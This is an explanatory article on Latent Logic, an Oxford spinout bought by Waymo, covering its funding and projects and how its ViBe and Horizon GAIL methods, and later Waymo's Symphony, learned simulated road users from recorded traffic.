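# Latent Logic: imitation learning of human road behaviour and its acquisition by Waymo

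## The company: aims, funding and sale to Waymo

Latent Logic was a British software company that made simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians for testing self-driving cars. Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, and João Messias, a robotics specialist, founded it in 2017 as a spinout from the university's Department of Computer Science. Its software learned from traffic-camera video how people drive, cycle and walk, and testers could place the simulated road users in a simulator. In December 2019 Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought Latent Logic and made Oxford its first engineering hub in Europe.

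### Who else is on the road

Some of the most important situations for a self-driving car to handle, such as a cyclist swerving round an opening car door or a child stepping out from behind a bus, are rare and too dangerous to stage with real people. In a simulator, a developer can run such a scene thousands of times with small changes. The car under test is fairly easy to simulate, because the simulator can run the same driving software as the real vehicle. Simulating the other road users is harder, and if they don't behave as real people do, the test won't reliably show how the car would perform on a real road.

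The simplest way to simulate other road users is to replay a recording of real traffic. A playback agent is a simulated road user that repeats its recorded movements whatever the others do. This works until the tested car behaves differently from the recorded car it replaces. Suppose two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart. In the recording, the front car brakes and the car behind starts braking one second later. In the simulation, the tested car replaces the front car and brakes two seconds earlier than that car did, slowing by 3 metres per second every second. The playback car behind it holds its speed for the next three seconds, as it did in the recording. By then the gap has shrunk to 6.5 metres and is closing at 9 metres per second. Even if the playback car then brakes equally hard, it drives through the tested car within another second.

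Playing back recorded traffic can make the simulator log a collision that almost any attentive driver would have avoided, and an engineer then has to work out that the tested car did nothing wrong. Playback can also hide the tested car's faults. A needlessly timid car may provoke the driver behind into a risky overtake, but a driver who did not overtake in the recording will not do so in the simulation.

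An interactive agent avoids this because it responds to what happens in the simulation. It has a policy, a rule that picks an action from what the road user observes. In the braking example, the policy slows the car as the gap ahead shrinks. Each rollout, or run of the simulation, can then reach situations that are not in the recording.

Programmers can write such a policy by hand: stay two seconds behind the car in front, give way at the dotted line. The trouble is the number of exceptions. Drivers edge forward to claim a gap, wave each other through, and treat an amber light differently on a wet evening, and someone has to think of each case and write it down. Latent Logic's own website made this argument, in a passage that Crowe quoted in *Waymo buys Latent Logic for simulation of human behavior* (2019): "an a-priori description of human behaviour in all possible situations is almost impossible".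 The company was selling the alternative, of course. But others in the industry saw the same gap. HORIBA MIRA, in *Smart simulation will speed up safe deployment of CAV technology*, complained that no commercial product yet had simulated road users capable of sophisticated decisions. (CAV stands for connected and autonomous vehicle. HORIBA MIRA is a British vehicle-testing company, and it was announcing a research project in which Latent Logic was one of its partners, so it was not a disinterested witness.)

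Latent Logic instead used imitation learning, also called learning from demonstration, which trains a system to act by showing it examples of others acting. Each example pairs what a road user could observe at some moment with what that person did next. Training adjusts a neural network, called the policy, until the actions it picks resemble those in the examples. The policy is usually written π(a | o), the probability of taking action a after observing o. Probabilities are useful because one driver may go when another would wait for the same gap in traffic, and a policy that always produced the average of the two actions would match neither driver.

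Imitation learning suits this job because it uses the recordings as the standard for how a simulated motorist should drive. In reinforcement learning, the other half of Whiteson's research, a system improves by trial and error against a numerical score. That works for a game with points, but for a simulated motorist somebody would have to write a score for driving like an ordinary person, which is about as hard as writing the rules by hand.

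### From Morpheus Labs to Latent Logic

The company began as Morpheus Labs. Crowe dates the spinout to 2017, but Oxford University Innovation (2018), the university's office for turning research into companies, listed Morpheus Labs among six spinouts from the first quarter of 2018 and described it as developing "virtual training worlds for other AI". Both dates could be right if the founders set up the company in 2017 and the university completed the formal spinout early the next year. The company was using the name Latent Logic by September 2018.

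Whiteson, the company's chief scientist, worked on deep reinforcement learning and imitation learning. He had come to Oxford in 2015 after eight years at the University of Amsterdam, according to his Oxford profile. Messias contributed expertise in robotics. The chief executive, Kirsty Lloyd-Jukes, had worked in the car business. CogX's short profile, *Kirsty Lloyd Jukes*, traces her career from the consultancy Oliver Wyman to the Automobile Association, the British breakdown service, where she was director of ventures and launched Car Genie, a connected-car product.

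Latent Logic offered "virtual humans" that plugged into a customer's preferred simulator through a standard programming interface. To make them, the company used computer vision to find and track road users in video, then imitation learning to turn the tracks into policies. On its website, it promised "completely realistic" virtual humans and artificial behaviour "indistinguishable" from the recorded kind. Testing these sales claims requires comparing the simulated behaviour with recordings that the system has not seen, and the company's first big public project included a plan to do roughly that.

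### Investors and grants

Latent Logic received money from private investors, who backed the company directly, and from government grants to research consortia it belonged to.

Oxford Capital, a venture capital firm that invests private clients' money, invested in Latent Logic in February 2018, just after the spinout. Oxford Sciences Innovation, a fund for university spinouts that is now Oxford Science Enterprises, was a co-investor, and Oxford Science Enterprises' *Kirsty Lloyd‑Jukes* still describes Latent Logic as one of its portfolio companies. By Oxford Capital's account, the company had a high-level proof of concept at that point, but no commercial team or prospective customers. It used the money to build a working version of its simulation with realistic driver behaviour. Oxford Capital has an interest in making its investment look decisive, but the timing is plausible for a firm only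 months old. Company databases give different totals for the money Latent Logic raised from investors, so the amount is uncertain.

The grants are better documented. In January 2018 the government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles opened a competition for simulation projects, and six won. According to the UK government's *UK Connected & Autonomous*, a booklet of September 2018, officials wanted simulation partly because proving safety by physical testing alone would take so long, and partly to help them design an approval process for self-driving vehicles. Latent Logic was in two of the winning consortia, for which the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles' *Collaborative R&D Competition Results* gives these sums:

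| Project | Grant | Total project cost | Latent Logic's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCAV | £2.7m | £3.9m | Leader of 11 organisations |
| VeriCAV | £2.4m | £3.4m | One of 8 partners, under HORIBA MIRA |

Latent Logic shared both grants with its consortium partners. The government published only a total for each consortium, so adding the £5.1 million to the company's fundraising would be a mistake. The grants show that independent assessors thought the idea worth backing when the company was about a year old, and were willing to let it lead a group that included the national mapping agency Ordnance Survey and the insurer Admiral.

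VeriCAV was the more technical of the two projects. Its partners wanted a test system that generated driving situations automatically and used the result of each test to choose the settings of the next. It too needed believable road users, or "smart actors", which the partners meant to build by combining machine learning with models of human cognition. The University of Leeds was to fit a set of them into the simulator, where they would interact with the automated driving system in a human-like way.

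### OmniCAV: a driving test in simulation

OmniCAV aimed to build something like a driving test for self-driving cars, for use by regulators, certification bodies, insurers and manufacturers. The University of Warwick's *New £2.7m research programme will use Artificial Intelligence powered pedestrians*, an announcement from October 2018, lists the data sources: detailed scans of real roads, traffic-camera data, accident records and analyses of near misses. The partners planned to use these to build a virtual copy of a real place, fill it with simulated road users with learned behaviour, and publish an open library of test scenarios.

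GIM International's *Ordnance Survey Underpins Driverless Car Testing in UK* (2018) describes the real place as a 32-kilometre circuit of Oxfordshire roads that included villages, towns, main roads and junctions. The consortium emphasised the rural stretches, which it said no existing simulation had studied. Ordnance Survey would map the circuit, the traffic-modelling company Aimsun would simulate the general flow of vehicles, and XPI Simulation would write the core simulator. Latent Logic led the project and was responsible for modelling the behaviour of individual people.

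Lloyd-Jukes argued at the launch that virtual driving tests were "the only way" to find out whether driverless cars could cope with country lanes as well as city streets. The project's plan, however, did not rely on simulation alone. The partners would check the simulator by comparing its results with measurements from the same locations, and at the end they would take an actual vehicle from the simulator to a test track and then onto public roads.

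Waymo bought Latent Logic about a year after OmniCAV began. The project continued with no obvious sign of Latent Logic, which had led it. Aimsun's project page, which is titled *VeriCAV* but describes OmniCAV, dates the work from December 2018 to November 2021, ending about a year later than originally planned. Its list of partners omits Latent Logic and includes Alchera Technologies, which was not in the 2018 announcements. Aimsun does not explain the change. A partner list in REF 2021, the national assessment of British university research, appears to cover the same project and includes both Alchera and a "Logic Ltd", so the two companies may have overlapped for a time. The sale is the obvious explanation for the change, though this is only a guess. A team inside Waymo would have been in an odd position leading work on a public certification tool for Waymo's competitors.

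The remaining partners did build a simulator. Ordnance Survey surveyed the circuit with lidar, which measures distances by laser, and the survey went into XPI's software together with Aimsun's traffic model. Researchers at Warwick ran scenarios in the simulator, repeated them on the test track or the Oxfordshire roads, and used the differences to correct the model. Aimsun says that thousands of simulated runs let the team pick out the unusual cases that needed a real test, and that this could replace a billion or more test miles with about a thousand. That saving depends on the simulator being right about which miles are safe to skip, and therefore on how realistically its road users behave. Aimsun's account describes traffic simulation and mapping in some detail but doesn't mention learned road users, and it is unclear whether Latent Logic's policies were ever part of the finished tool.

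### The sale to Waymo

Waymo announced the purchase on 12 December 2019 but did not disclose the price. Whiteson, Messias and Lloyd-Jukes joined Waymo, along with engineers and technicians, as Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Acquires U.K.-Based AI Firm That Simulates Human Behavior* (2019) reported the same day. The team stayed in Oxford and became part of Waymo's research group.

The University of Oxford's *Waymo acquires Latent Logic to accelerate progress towards safe, driverless vehicles* gives the stated reasons for the acquisition. Waymo expected the team's skill in imitation and reinforcement learning to speed up its work on simulation, behaviour prediction and planning, and to help it expand into more complex and varied places. Prediction means forecasting what nearby road users will do in the next few seconds, and planning means choosing the car's own path. Simulation, prediction and planning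 are closely related. A model that can generate what a cyclist might plausibly do next is useful both in a simulator and as a forecast on board a moving car, and a policy that drives like a competent human is at least a starting point for a planner.

Waymo had more use for better simulated people, and for staff who knew how to make them, than for another simulator. According to Crowe, it had announced in July 2019 that its software had driven 10 billion simulated miles. It had also recently begun running some taxis near Phoenix, Arizona, without safety drivers, though Crowe expected that service to stay very local for some time.

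The sale looks less unexpected in the seller's-side account given by Oxford Capital, which worked with Latent Logic's management and Oxford Sciences Innovation to draw up a list of companies to approach. Waymo was looking for a partner through which to enter Europe and set up an engineering hub. Waymo's public statement focuses on the technology and the investor's account on geography, but the two are compatible because a team of machine-learning researchers in Oxford offered both.

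Oxford Capital aims to sell its holdings after five to seven years but sold its stake in Latent Logic in less than two. It describes the returns as high but gives no figure. David Mott, the firm's founder partner, told the podcast Oxford+ that the company had led to "a brilliant outcome". Latent Logic had set out to supply virtual humans to anybody with a simulator, but after the sale the people who made them worked for a single developer. On the day of the sale, Crowe described the technology by quoting an archived copy of the company's website.

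### Oxford and London since the sale

The Oxford hub still works on simulation. Waymo (2025) called London and Oxford its first engineering hubs outside the United States, with teams working on large-scale closed-loop simulation. "Closed-loop" means that the tested car's actions change what happens next, unlike in playback. Latent Logic's original line of work therefore appears to have continued after the acquisition, although Waymo has not published how many of Latent Logic's staff remain. In April 2026 Waymo said it was also putting more money into its UK team.

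Waymo announced in October 2025 that it would bring its ride-hailing service to London. After trials on a closed course, trained staff manually drove its vehicles for tens of thousands of miles on London roads, and engineers used those drives to train the driving software in a simulated London. Waymo (2026) reported on 14 April 2026 that the cars had begun driving themselves in the city, with specialists behind the wheel. The Independent's *Waymo announces ambitious timeline for London launch of its driverless taxis* gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for a fully driverless service.

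That target looked doubtful by September. Britain had opened a permit scheme for driverless passenger trials on 15 May, but no operator in London had completed even its first stage by 4 September, according to Popa (2026) in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. The day before, Uber and the British company Wayve had started carrying paying passengers in what the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) called the city's first self-driving taxi service. The service ran under an ordinary private-hire licence, which requires a licensed driver in the seat who stays legally responsible for the journey. On 10 September, in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, Kersley (2026) blamed technical trouble, infighting at Transport for London and a power struggle in City Hall. Fortune (2025) had reported that a full commercial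 rollout would have to wait until the Automated Vehicles Act took full effect in the second half of 2027.

Lloyd-Jukes joined Oxford Science Enterprises in March 2024 to develop a new company and is now chief executive of Stateful Robotics, which she founded with three Oxford researchers, according to Amadeus Capital's *Stateful Robotics raises $4.8m to bring long-horizon intelligence to robotics*. Whiteson's Oxford profile describes him as a professor of computer science and a senior staff research scientist at Waymo UK, but it is undated, so it is unclear whether he still held the Waymo post in late 2026. He is also joining a publicly funded laboratory that Oxford will host with University College London and Imperial College London. Its programme includes robots that learn in the physical world from limited data, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Anisoara Calinescu and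 Professor Shimon Whiteson join new UK AI research*.

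## How traffic-camera video became simulated drivers

Latent Logic published its method in 2018, while it was still independent. *Learning from Demonstration in the Wild* (Behbahani, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2018) described ViBe, short for "video to behaviour", a system that turned ordinary traffic-camera footage into simulated drivers. All eleven authors, including Whiteson and Messias, listed Latent Logic as an affiliation. The peer-reviewed version appeared under the same title at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in 2019.

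Traffic cameras were attractive because they were already recording people driving normally. Earlier work on learned driver models mostly relied on hand-labelled data, synthetic data or specially installed equipment. But the camera footage was unlabelled and came from a single distorted viewpoint, so much of ViBe went into working out where each road user was.

### From video to tracks

The team started with Mask R-CNN, an existing neural network that finds objects in an image and draws a box round each one. It was already trained on a general collection of labelled photographs, so the team didn't have to label traffic footage to train it. They kept the boxes for cars, buses, trucks, pedestrians and bicycles and discarded the rest.

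A bounding box gives a vehicle's position in the image, but the simulator needs its position on the road. Converting one to the other requires the camera's location, angle and lens distortion. Engineers usually measure these by holding a printed checkerboard in front of the lens. The team had no access to the camera, so they marked the same landmarks in the camera image and in a Google Maps satellite image of the junction. The matching points let them correct the distortion and calculate the camera matrix, the set of numbers that relates positions in the world to positions in the image.

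This still leaves depth unknown, because each point in a flat image could lie anywhere along a line from the camera. The team resolved this by assuming that every object of a given class sits at a fixed height above the ground. The assumption is crude, and an unusually tall van, for instance, would be placed slightly farther from the camera than it really was.

ViBe next linked the boxes in successive frames into tracks, each following one road user. The simplest tracker links two boxes if they overlap enough from one frame to the next, and loses a car as soon as a lorry hides it. ViBe added a prediction of where each road user would be next, using a Kalman filter, a standard tool for following a moving object through noisy measurements. It also compared appearance, using a network trained for each scene to judge whether two image patches showed the same object. The team avoided hand-labelling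 the training examples by counting patches from one short overlap-based track as the same object and patches from tracks far apart in time as different ones. A new box joined a track if it was near the predicted position and looked similar enough. ViBe then tried to match the remaining boxes by overlap.

To check the tracker, the team labelled 43 tracks by hand and compared ViBe with a plain overlap tracker and with Deep SORT, a leading tracker at the time.

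| Tracker | Tracks produced (true number 43) | Identity precision | Identity recall | Combined score (IDF1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap only | 400 | 50.3% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| Deep SORT | 129 | 66.6% | 69.7% | 68.1% |
| ViBe | 97 | 68.1% | 73.1% | 70.5% |

Identity precision is the share of the tracker's detections that it assigned to the right road user, and identity recall is the share of the hand-labelled detections that it assigned correctly. ViBe's lead over Deep SORT is small, partly because the team used its own appearance network in Deep SORT. Behbahani and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to ViBe predicting movement in three dimensions rather than in the flat image.

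ViBe produced 97 tracks for 43 real ones, so it broke the average journey into more than two pieces. The authors consider this fairly harmless because the extra tracks were fragments of real journeys rather than cars that didn't exist. But the last position in a track later served as the simulated driver's destination, so a track that broke off halfway round a roundabout gave its driver a destination in the middle of the road. The authors describe filters for collisions and implausible speeds but none for fragments like these.

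### The rebuilt roundabout

The Dutch city of Purmerend supplied video of one of its roundabouts. The team rebuilt the roundabout in Unity, a commercial game engine, using Google Maps as a guide to the roads, pavements and zebra crossings. Their simulator could start from any moment in the footage, play back the tracks from there, and let a policy control a car.

All the simulated cars shared one policy network. Each car ran its own copy with its own surroundings as input, so cars in different positions could act differently. A single controller that chose every car's action jointly would have too many options to consider. Ten cars with only five possible actions each give nearly ten million combinations. Such a controller would also have difficulty handling cars that entered or left the scene.

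At each step, a simulated driver received 64 imitation lidar readings spread over a full circle. These covered fixed features, such as the road and zebra crossings, and the distance and speed of other road users. The driver also received its heading, its distance from its goal and the exit it was supposed to take. The network had no memory of earlier steps, but the team reported that this worked well in practice.

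The output was a displacement, meaning how far to move in each of two directions, and the simulator moved the car by that amount. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes similar work at Stanford University, where the policy instead chose an acceleration and a rate of turn, and a model of vehicle motion worked out where the car went. Latent Logic's method was easier to build, but nothing in the published description rules out movements that a real car could not make. Latent Logic's team suggested separate motion models for each type of road user as a later improvement.

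### Why copying the next action goes wrong

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, is the obvious way to train a simulated driver from the tracks. It trains a network to predict the driver's next movement from each recorded moment, and does not require a simulator.

The weakness is that the recordings contain only situations that human drivers got into. If the policy drifts 20 centimetres too close to the kerb, where few recorded drivers ever were, its next prediction is less reliable and may take it even closer. In this process, called compounding error, small mistakes lead the policy into states unlike its training data, where it makes larger ones.

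*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how quickly an imitating policy's mistakes can accumulate. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs at a step when it is in a state the expert would visit, and let T be the number of steps. If errors didn't affect later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. In the worst case it can grow in proportion to T²ε, because the policy has T chances to make a first mistake and may then keep making mistakes for the rest of the run. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10.

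T²ε is an upper limit, and the error in real driving is often smaller. But the Stanford group saw the same pattern when they trained models on 45 minutes of traffic on a Los Angeles highway. Behavioural cloning was competitive over short stretches but accumulated error over longer ones.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the policy drives, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the answers are added to the training data. The drivers filmed in Purmerend couldn't be asked. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case even an expert who answers questions can't remove the quadratic growth in error without further assumptions. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) showed that knowing how each action changes the state does help.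 A simulator supplies something close to that knowledge, and Latent Logic's method made heavy use of one.

### Learning against a discriminator

ViBe built on generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had introduced two years earlier. GAIL trains two networks against each other. The policy drives in the simulator, and a discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the recorded kind. The policy then changes so as to make that harder. In symbols, training looks for

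min_θ max_φ { E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_H[log(1 − D(s, a))] }

where

- s is the state as the driver observes it, and a is the action taken in it;
- π is the policy, and θ stands for its adjustable weights;
- D is the discriminator, φ stands for its weights, and D(s, a) is its estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the pair (s, a) came from the policy and not from a human;
- E_π is the average over pairs that the policy produces in the simulator, and E_H is the average over pairs from the recordings;
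- log is the natural logarithm.

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to increase the expression and the policy's weights to decrease it. The expression is large when D is near 1 for simulated pairs and near 0 for human ones. If the policy matched human behaviour perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than output 0.5 for every pair.

The policy improves by reinforcement learning. Its reward for each action is −log D(s, a), where D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action is simulated. An action rated 90% likely to be simulated gets a reward of about 0.1, and one rated 10% likely gets about 2.3. The reward serves as the numerical score for "driving like an ordinary person" that nobody could write by hand. This training also addresses compounding error, because the policy learns in the situations that its own actions lead to. If it drifts towards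 the kerb, it gets low rewards there and higher ones for moves that bring it back to where people drive.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a humanoid walk. On the humanoid task, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Behavioural cloning did better on one task, reaching with a simple arm. GAIL also needed a lot of training in the simulator.

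At a busy roundabout, an untrained policy soon drives off the road or hits somebody, and the discriminator quickly learns to recognise everything it does as simulated. If it gives two actions scores of 0.999 and 0.998, their rewards are about 0.001 and 0.002. The second is better, but the difference is so small that the policy learns little from it.

### Horizon GAIL

The team used Horizon GAIL to limit how far an untrained policy can stray. Each practice run starts from a random moment in a recorded journey, with every road user in its recorded position. The policy controls the car for H steps, where H is the horizon, and then the run stops. H starts at 1, so the policy at first takes a single action from a situation that a real driver was in. H then increases during training.

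Stopping after one step could teach the policy to choose actions for their immediate reward alone. To prevent this, Horizon GAIL uses a critic, a third network that estimates how much reward would have followed if the run had continued. The policy learns from the rewards it collected plus the critic's estimate.

When H is 1, the method is close to behavioural cloning, except that the simulator carries out the action and the method also learns from the resulting state. Horizon GAIL increases H to move from this towards ordinary GAIL, which has no limit on H.

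Training ran for 5,000 rounds, or epochs, of 1,024 simulated steps each, about 5.1 million steps in total. The horizon started at one step and grew by one every 100 epochs, reaching 50 for the last 100. An epoch's steps therefore came from about a thousand different recorded moments at first and from about 20 longer stretches by the end.

The longest practice run was 50 steps, or about 3.3 seconds if each step matched one frame of the 15-frame-per-second video. That is probably less than a full trip through the roundabout. The team also tried lengthening the horizon every 50 epochs and every 200, which would end at about 100 and 25 steps, and found no significant difference in performance. The gradual start therefore seems to have mattered more than the exact final length.

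PS-GAIL, one of the methods the team compared with its own, addresses a different problem. A policy trained to control one car among recorded cars that never react to it can fail when it controls all of them, because one car's small error disturbs its neighbours. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (2018) introduced PS-GAIL, which gradually increases the number of cars the shared policy controls during training. Behbahani and colleagues describe their own training in terms of one car at a time. They thought the two schedules could be combined but did not test this.

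Developers still combine practice in a simulator with methods that keep behaviour close to what was recorded. In *SPACeR*, Chang and Rangesh (2026) describe simulated road users at the company Applied Intuition that train by reinforcement learning among copies of themselves, while the method keeps their behaviour close to human driving.

### The driving test at Purmerend

ViBe extracted about 10,000 car tracks from 850 minutes of video. The team divided the tracks into sets for training, choosing settings and final testing, with no overlap in time. They compared Horizon GAIL with behavioural cloning, ordinary GAIL and PS-GAIL, tuning each separately.

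Each method controlled every car in four simulations of 4,000 steps, each lasting roughly four and a half minutes at the video's frame rate. Pedestrians and other road users replayed their recorded movements. Cars that collided stayed in the simulation so that the team could see how each method performed over the whole run.

The team counted collisions and cars that failed to reach their goal. They also compared the simulated traffic with the recordings on speed, on the places cars occupied, and on velocity and place together. For these comparisons they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If one speed reading is drawn at random, with an even chance that it comes from the recordings or the simulation, the divergence is the average amount of information the reading provides about its source. If the two sets of speeds have the same distribution,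 the reading provides no information and the divergence is 0. If they have no speeds in common, the reading always identifies its source and the divergence is 1 bit. If half the recorded readings are slow and half fast, but all the simulated ones are slow, the divergence is about 0.31 bits.

Horizon GAIL outperformed the other three methods, with the paths most like the recorded ones and the fewest collisions. Behavioural cloning did well against ordinary GAIL and PS-GAIL, which the paper attributes to the large amount of data, but its errors built up and its cars soon left plausible paths. The two older GAIL methods were unstable during training. In PS-GAIL, adding cars too early let the discriminator learn to identify them as simulated too quickly.

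The comparison was reasonably fair to the methods that lost. The team used each method's best epoch, which helps unstable methods by ignoring their bad epochs, and Horizon GAIL still performed best. Its absolute performance is harder to judge, because the paper plots the driving results without printing the numbers and compares Horizon GAIL only with other learned policies. The Stanford study included a rule-based driver, which stayed on the road for long stretches, as did the GAIL drivers. Latent Logic's paper did not test the company's sales argument that hand-written rules could not match learned behaviour.

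The divergence scores can also miss unrealistic responses to other drivers. For example, real drivers might wait at the entry line when a car is coming round, while simulated drivers wait just as often but at random. Both groups could spend the same time in the same places at the same speeds, and the divergence would be close to zero. The collision count would reveal some of these errors, but not those where a driver pulls out and another brakes in time to avoid a crash. None of the measures directly tested whether simulated drivers responded to others as people do, even though such responses are the main reason to prefer interactive agents to playback.

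### How realistic was "completely realistic"?

Latent Logic promised "completely realistic" virtual humans with "indistinguishable" behaviour on its website, according to an archived copy quoted by Crowe. "Indistinguishable" fairly describes GAIL's aim, but the published evidence fell well short of showing that Latent Logic had achieved it.

That evidence came from one roundabout. The test used footage from different hours than the training data, but with the same kerbs, exits and zebra crossings, so it could not show whether the policy would work at a crossroads or even at another roundabout. The policy controlled only cars. ViBe tracked pedestrians and cyclists, and the company sold simulated versions of both, but the experiment did not test a learned policy for either. Each car's exit and final position came from the recording, so the policy only had to determine how the car got there.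 A customer building a new scene would have to supply believable destinations.

In the team's patent application, *Behaviour Models for Autonomous Vehicle Simulators*, first filed in Britain in March 2018, Whiteson, Messias and colleagues (2021) proposed training until the discriminator's similarity score passed a set threshold, and treated a high score as the mark of human-like behaviour. But the discriminator is another network trained on the same recordings, so a high score means only that this network can't tell simulated behaviour from recorded behaviour. A better network, or a person watching the screen, might. The applicants also said the simulated behaviour would vary, with hidden variables in the policy representing different driving styles, but the ViBe experiment did not test that feature.

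Before training, the team discarded every track that involved a collision or a very high speed as a tracking error, so the training data contained no crashes. Most of these tracks surely were errors, since a misplaced box can easily make two cars overlap and a real crash is unlikely in 14 hours at one roundabout. But the filter would also have removed any real crash, and perhaps some real speeding. Training discouraged crashes further, because a collision ended the practice run and, since the reward is always positive, the car lost any reward it would have received afterwards. This made the ordinary traffic more believable, since most drivers avoid crashes. But a tester who wanted to know how a self-driving car copes with somebody who pulls out without looking would have needed another source for that driver.

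## What the team developed at Waymo

The sale gave the Latent Logic team much better recordings. ViBe had used 850 minutes of video from one camera over one roundabout. Waymo's cars record the traffic around them with cameras and lidar wherever they drive. The company's perception software extracts each road user's position, speed and heading from those recordings, alongside a map of the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. The team no longer had to work out a camera's angle from satellite pictures.

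Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022) described the clearest successor to ViBe in *Symphony*. They trained simulated drivers on 1.1 million recorded 30-second segments, about 9,200 hours if none overlap, or some 650 times as much as the Purmerend footage. The paper cites ViBe as earlier work on the same problem. Whiteson and Kyriacos Shiarlis are the only two of ViBe's eleven authors who also co-wrote *Symphony*, so the research continued at Waymo with mostly new colleagues.

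### Running 16 simulations and dropping the worst

Compounding error persisted even with more data. Simulated drivers trained by behavioural cloning on Waymo's recordings still collided in about one in six ten-second scenes. To address this, Symphony ran several versions of each scene at once and repeatedly discarded the ones that looked least human.

Each simulation starts from a recorded scene. In the main experiments the policy controls two vehicles. One replaces Waymo's own car, and the other is usually a vehicle that car has to interact with, such as one merging into its lane. Every other road user is a playback agent. The policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, so two rollouts from the same start can differ, and Symphony runs 16 rollouts in parallel.

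Five times a second, a discriminator estimates how likely it is that each controlled vehicle's behaviour is simulated. Every two seconds, Symphony adds together the two vehicles' highest estimates from that period and ranks the 16 rollouts by the total. It drops the eight with the highest totals and copies the other eight. Each copy starts from the same state as its original, but Symphony chooses its actions separately, so the two soon differ. If a car drifts towards the kerb in the third second, its rollout will probably be dropped by the end of the fourth.

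Training works the same way but uses four rollouts instead of 16, and the surviving rollouts help train both networks. The discriminator learns to tell them from real traffic, which is harder than spotting the clumsy ones. In the version based on behavioural cloning, the policy learns from both the surviving rollouts and the human recordings, so, as in GAIL, it learns from situations that its own driving led to.

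Pruning gives the simulated drivers a little foresight. If a driver pulls out in front of a playback car and this looks wrong a second later, pruning removes that rollout, and the drivers in the remaining rollouts seem to have known what was coming. Igl and colleagues accept this because they want believable traffic based on a recording, though such foresight would not be legitimate in a forecast.

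### How pruning can erase a left turn

Suppose one driver in eight turns left at a junction. Of 16 rollouts, 14 go straight on and two turn left. Turning is harder to simulate well, so the discriminator gives the left turns a 60% chance of being simulated and the others between 40% and 55%. Both left turns are believable, but they rank last, so Symphony drops them along with six others. All 16 rollouts now go straight on. If this happens every time, the result is what researchers call mode collapse. Each run looks realistic by itself, but a tester can run the junction a thousand times without seeing a left turn.

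Symphony prevents this by first choosing a route, which is a sequence of lane segments. A separate network picks the route based on the starting scene, and it learns to pick each route about as often as the recorded drivers did. All 16 rollouts then follow that route. In the example, all 16 rollouts turn left in about one simulation in eight, so pruning in those simulations can only select the better-driven left turns.

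This protects only the choice of route. Pruning could still remove an unusual way of driving the same route, such as hesitating for a long time before turning. The paper lists driver personality as future work.

### What Symphony gained and lost

The team added pruning and routes, separately and together, to two existing methods. One was behavioural cloning. The other was MGAIL, a form of GAIL that improves the policy by passing the discriminator's score back through the simulator's equations of motion. These are the main results on 10,000 of Waymo's own test segments:

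| Method | Scenes with a collision | Time off the road | Closest of 16 rollouts to the recording | Route divergence (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 0.99% | 0.40% | – | – |
| Behavioural cloning | 16.65% | 2.16% | 2.16 m | 2.82 |
| with routes | 17.25% | 1.69% | 2.01 m | 1.38 |
| with pruning | 1.84% | 0.35% | 2.07 m | 5.28 |
| with both | 1.80% | 0.34% | 1.96 m | 1.24 |
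| MGAIL | 5.34% | 0.83% | 3.95 m | 1.88 |
| with both | 2.40% | 0.70% | 2.73 m | 2.35 |

Lower is better in every column. Recorded traffic has some apparent collisions because perception errors and box-shaped outlines make vehicles seem to overlap. Route divergence is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, like the measure used at Purmerend, but it compares how sharply simulated and recorded drivers turned where a lane split into several.

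Pruning cut collisions by a factor of nine but nearly doubled the route divergence. The manoeuvres lost were mostly right turns. Despite this loss, the distance from the recorded path to the closest of the 16 rollouts fell slightly, because only one rollout has to pass near the path for that distance to be small. Adding routes restored the turns without bringing back the collisions.

The results were more mixed on the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset, from which the team took 64,500 segments with many merges, lane changes and turns. Pruning and routes together cut collisions from 24.65% to 4.86%. But route divergence was 1.32 for plain behavioural cloning, compared with 2.82 for the full method and 5.84 for pruning alone. The estimates are noisy, but they suggest that choosing routes first recovered only part of the diversity lost through pruning.

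Symphony's drivers were still much worse than people at avoiding each other. If every collision in the recorded traffic was a false alarm, the best version added one real collision roughly every 120 scenes, or every 20 minutes of simulated traffic. The collision rate rose to 7.76% when scenes lasted 20 seconds, and to 5.18% when the policy controlled eight vehicles in a ten-second scene. In both harder tests, pruning without routes produced fewer collisions than pruning with them, so some of the trade-off between realism and diversity remained. As in the ViBe experiment, the policy controlled only vehicles.

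### Separating a driver's intentions from the traffic lights

A route shows where a driver is going but reveals little about how they drive. In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Igl, Shah and colleagues (2023), again including Whiteson and Shiarlis, tried to capture both for simulated road users. A network condenses a recorded driver's whole journey into a short code, called a type, which might represent a destination, an aggressive style or poor attention. The policy then learns to reproduce the journey from the type. A new simulation has no recorded future to condense, so the simulator draws a type at random.

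This can go badly wrong at a traffic light. Suppose the light is red in half the recordings and green in the rest, and every driver obeys it. The type could encode only whether the driver stopped or went. A policy that follows the type and ignores the light would then reproduce every recording perfectly in training. In a new simulation, however, the type is chosen at random, so half the time when the light is red, the type is "went" and the car drives into the junction.

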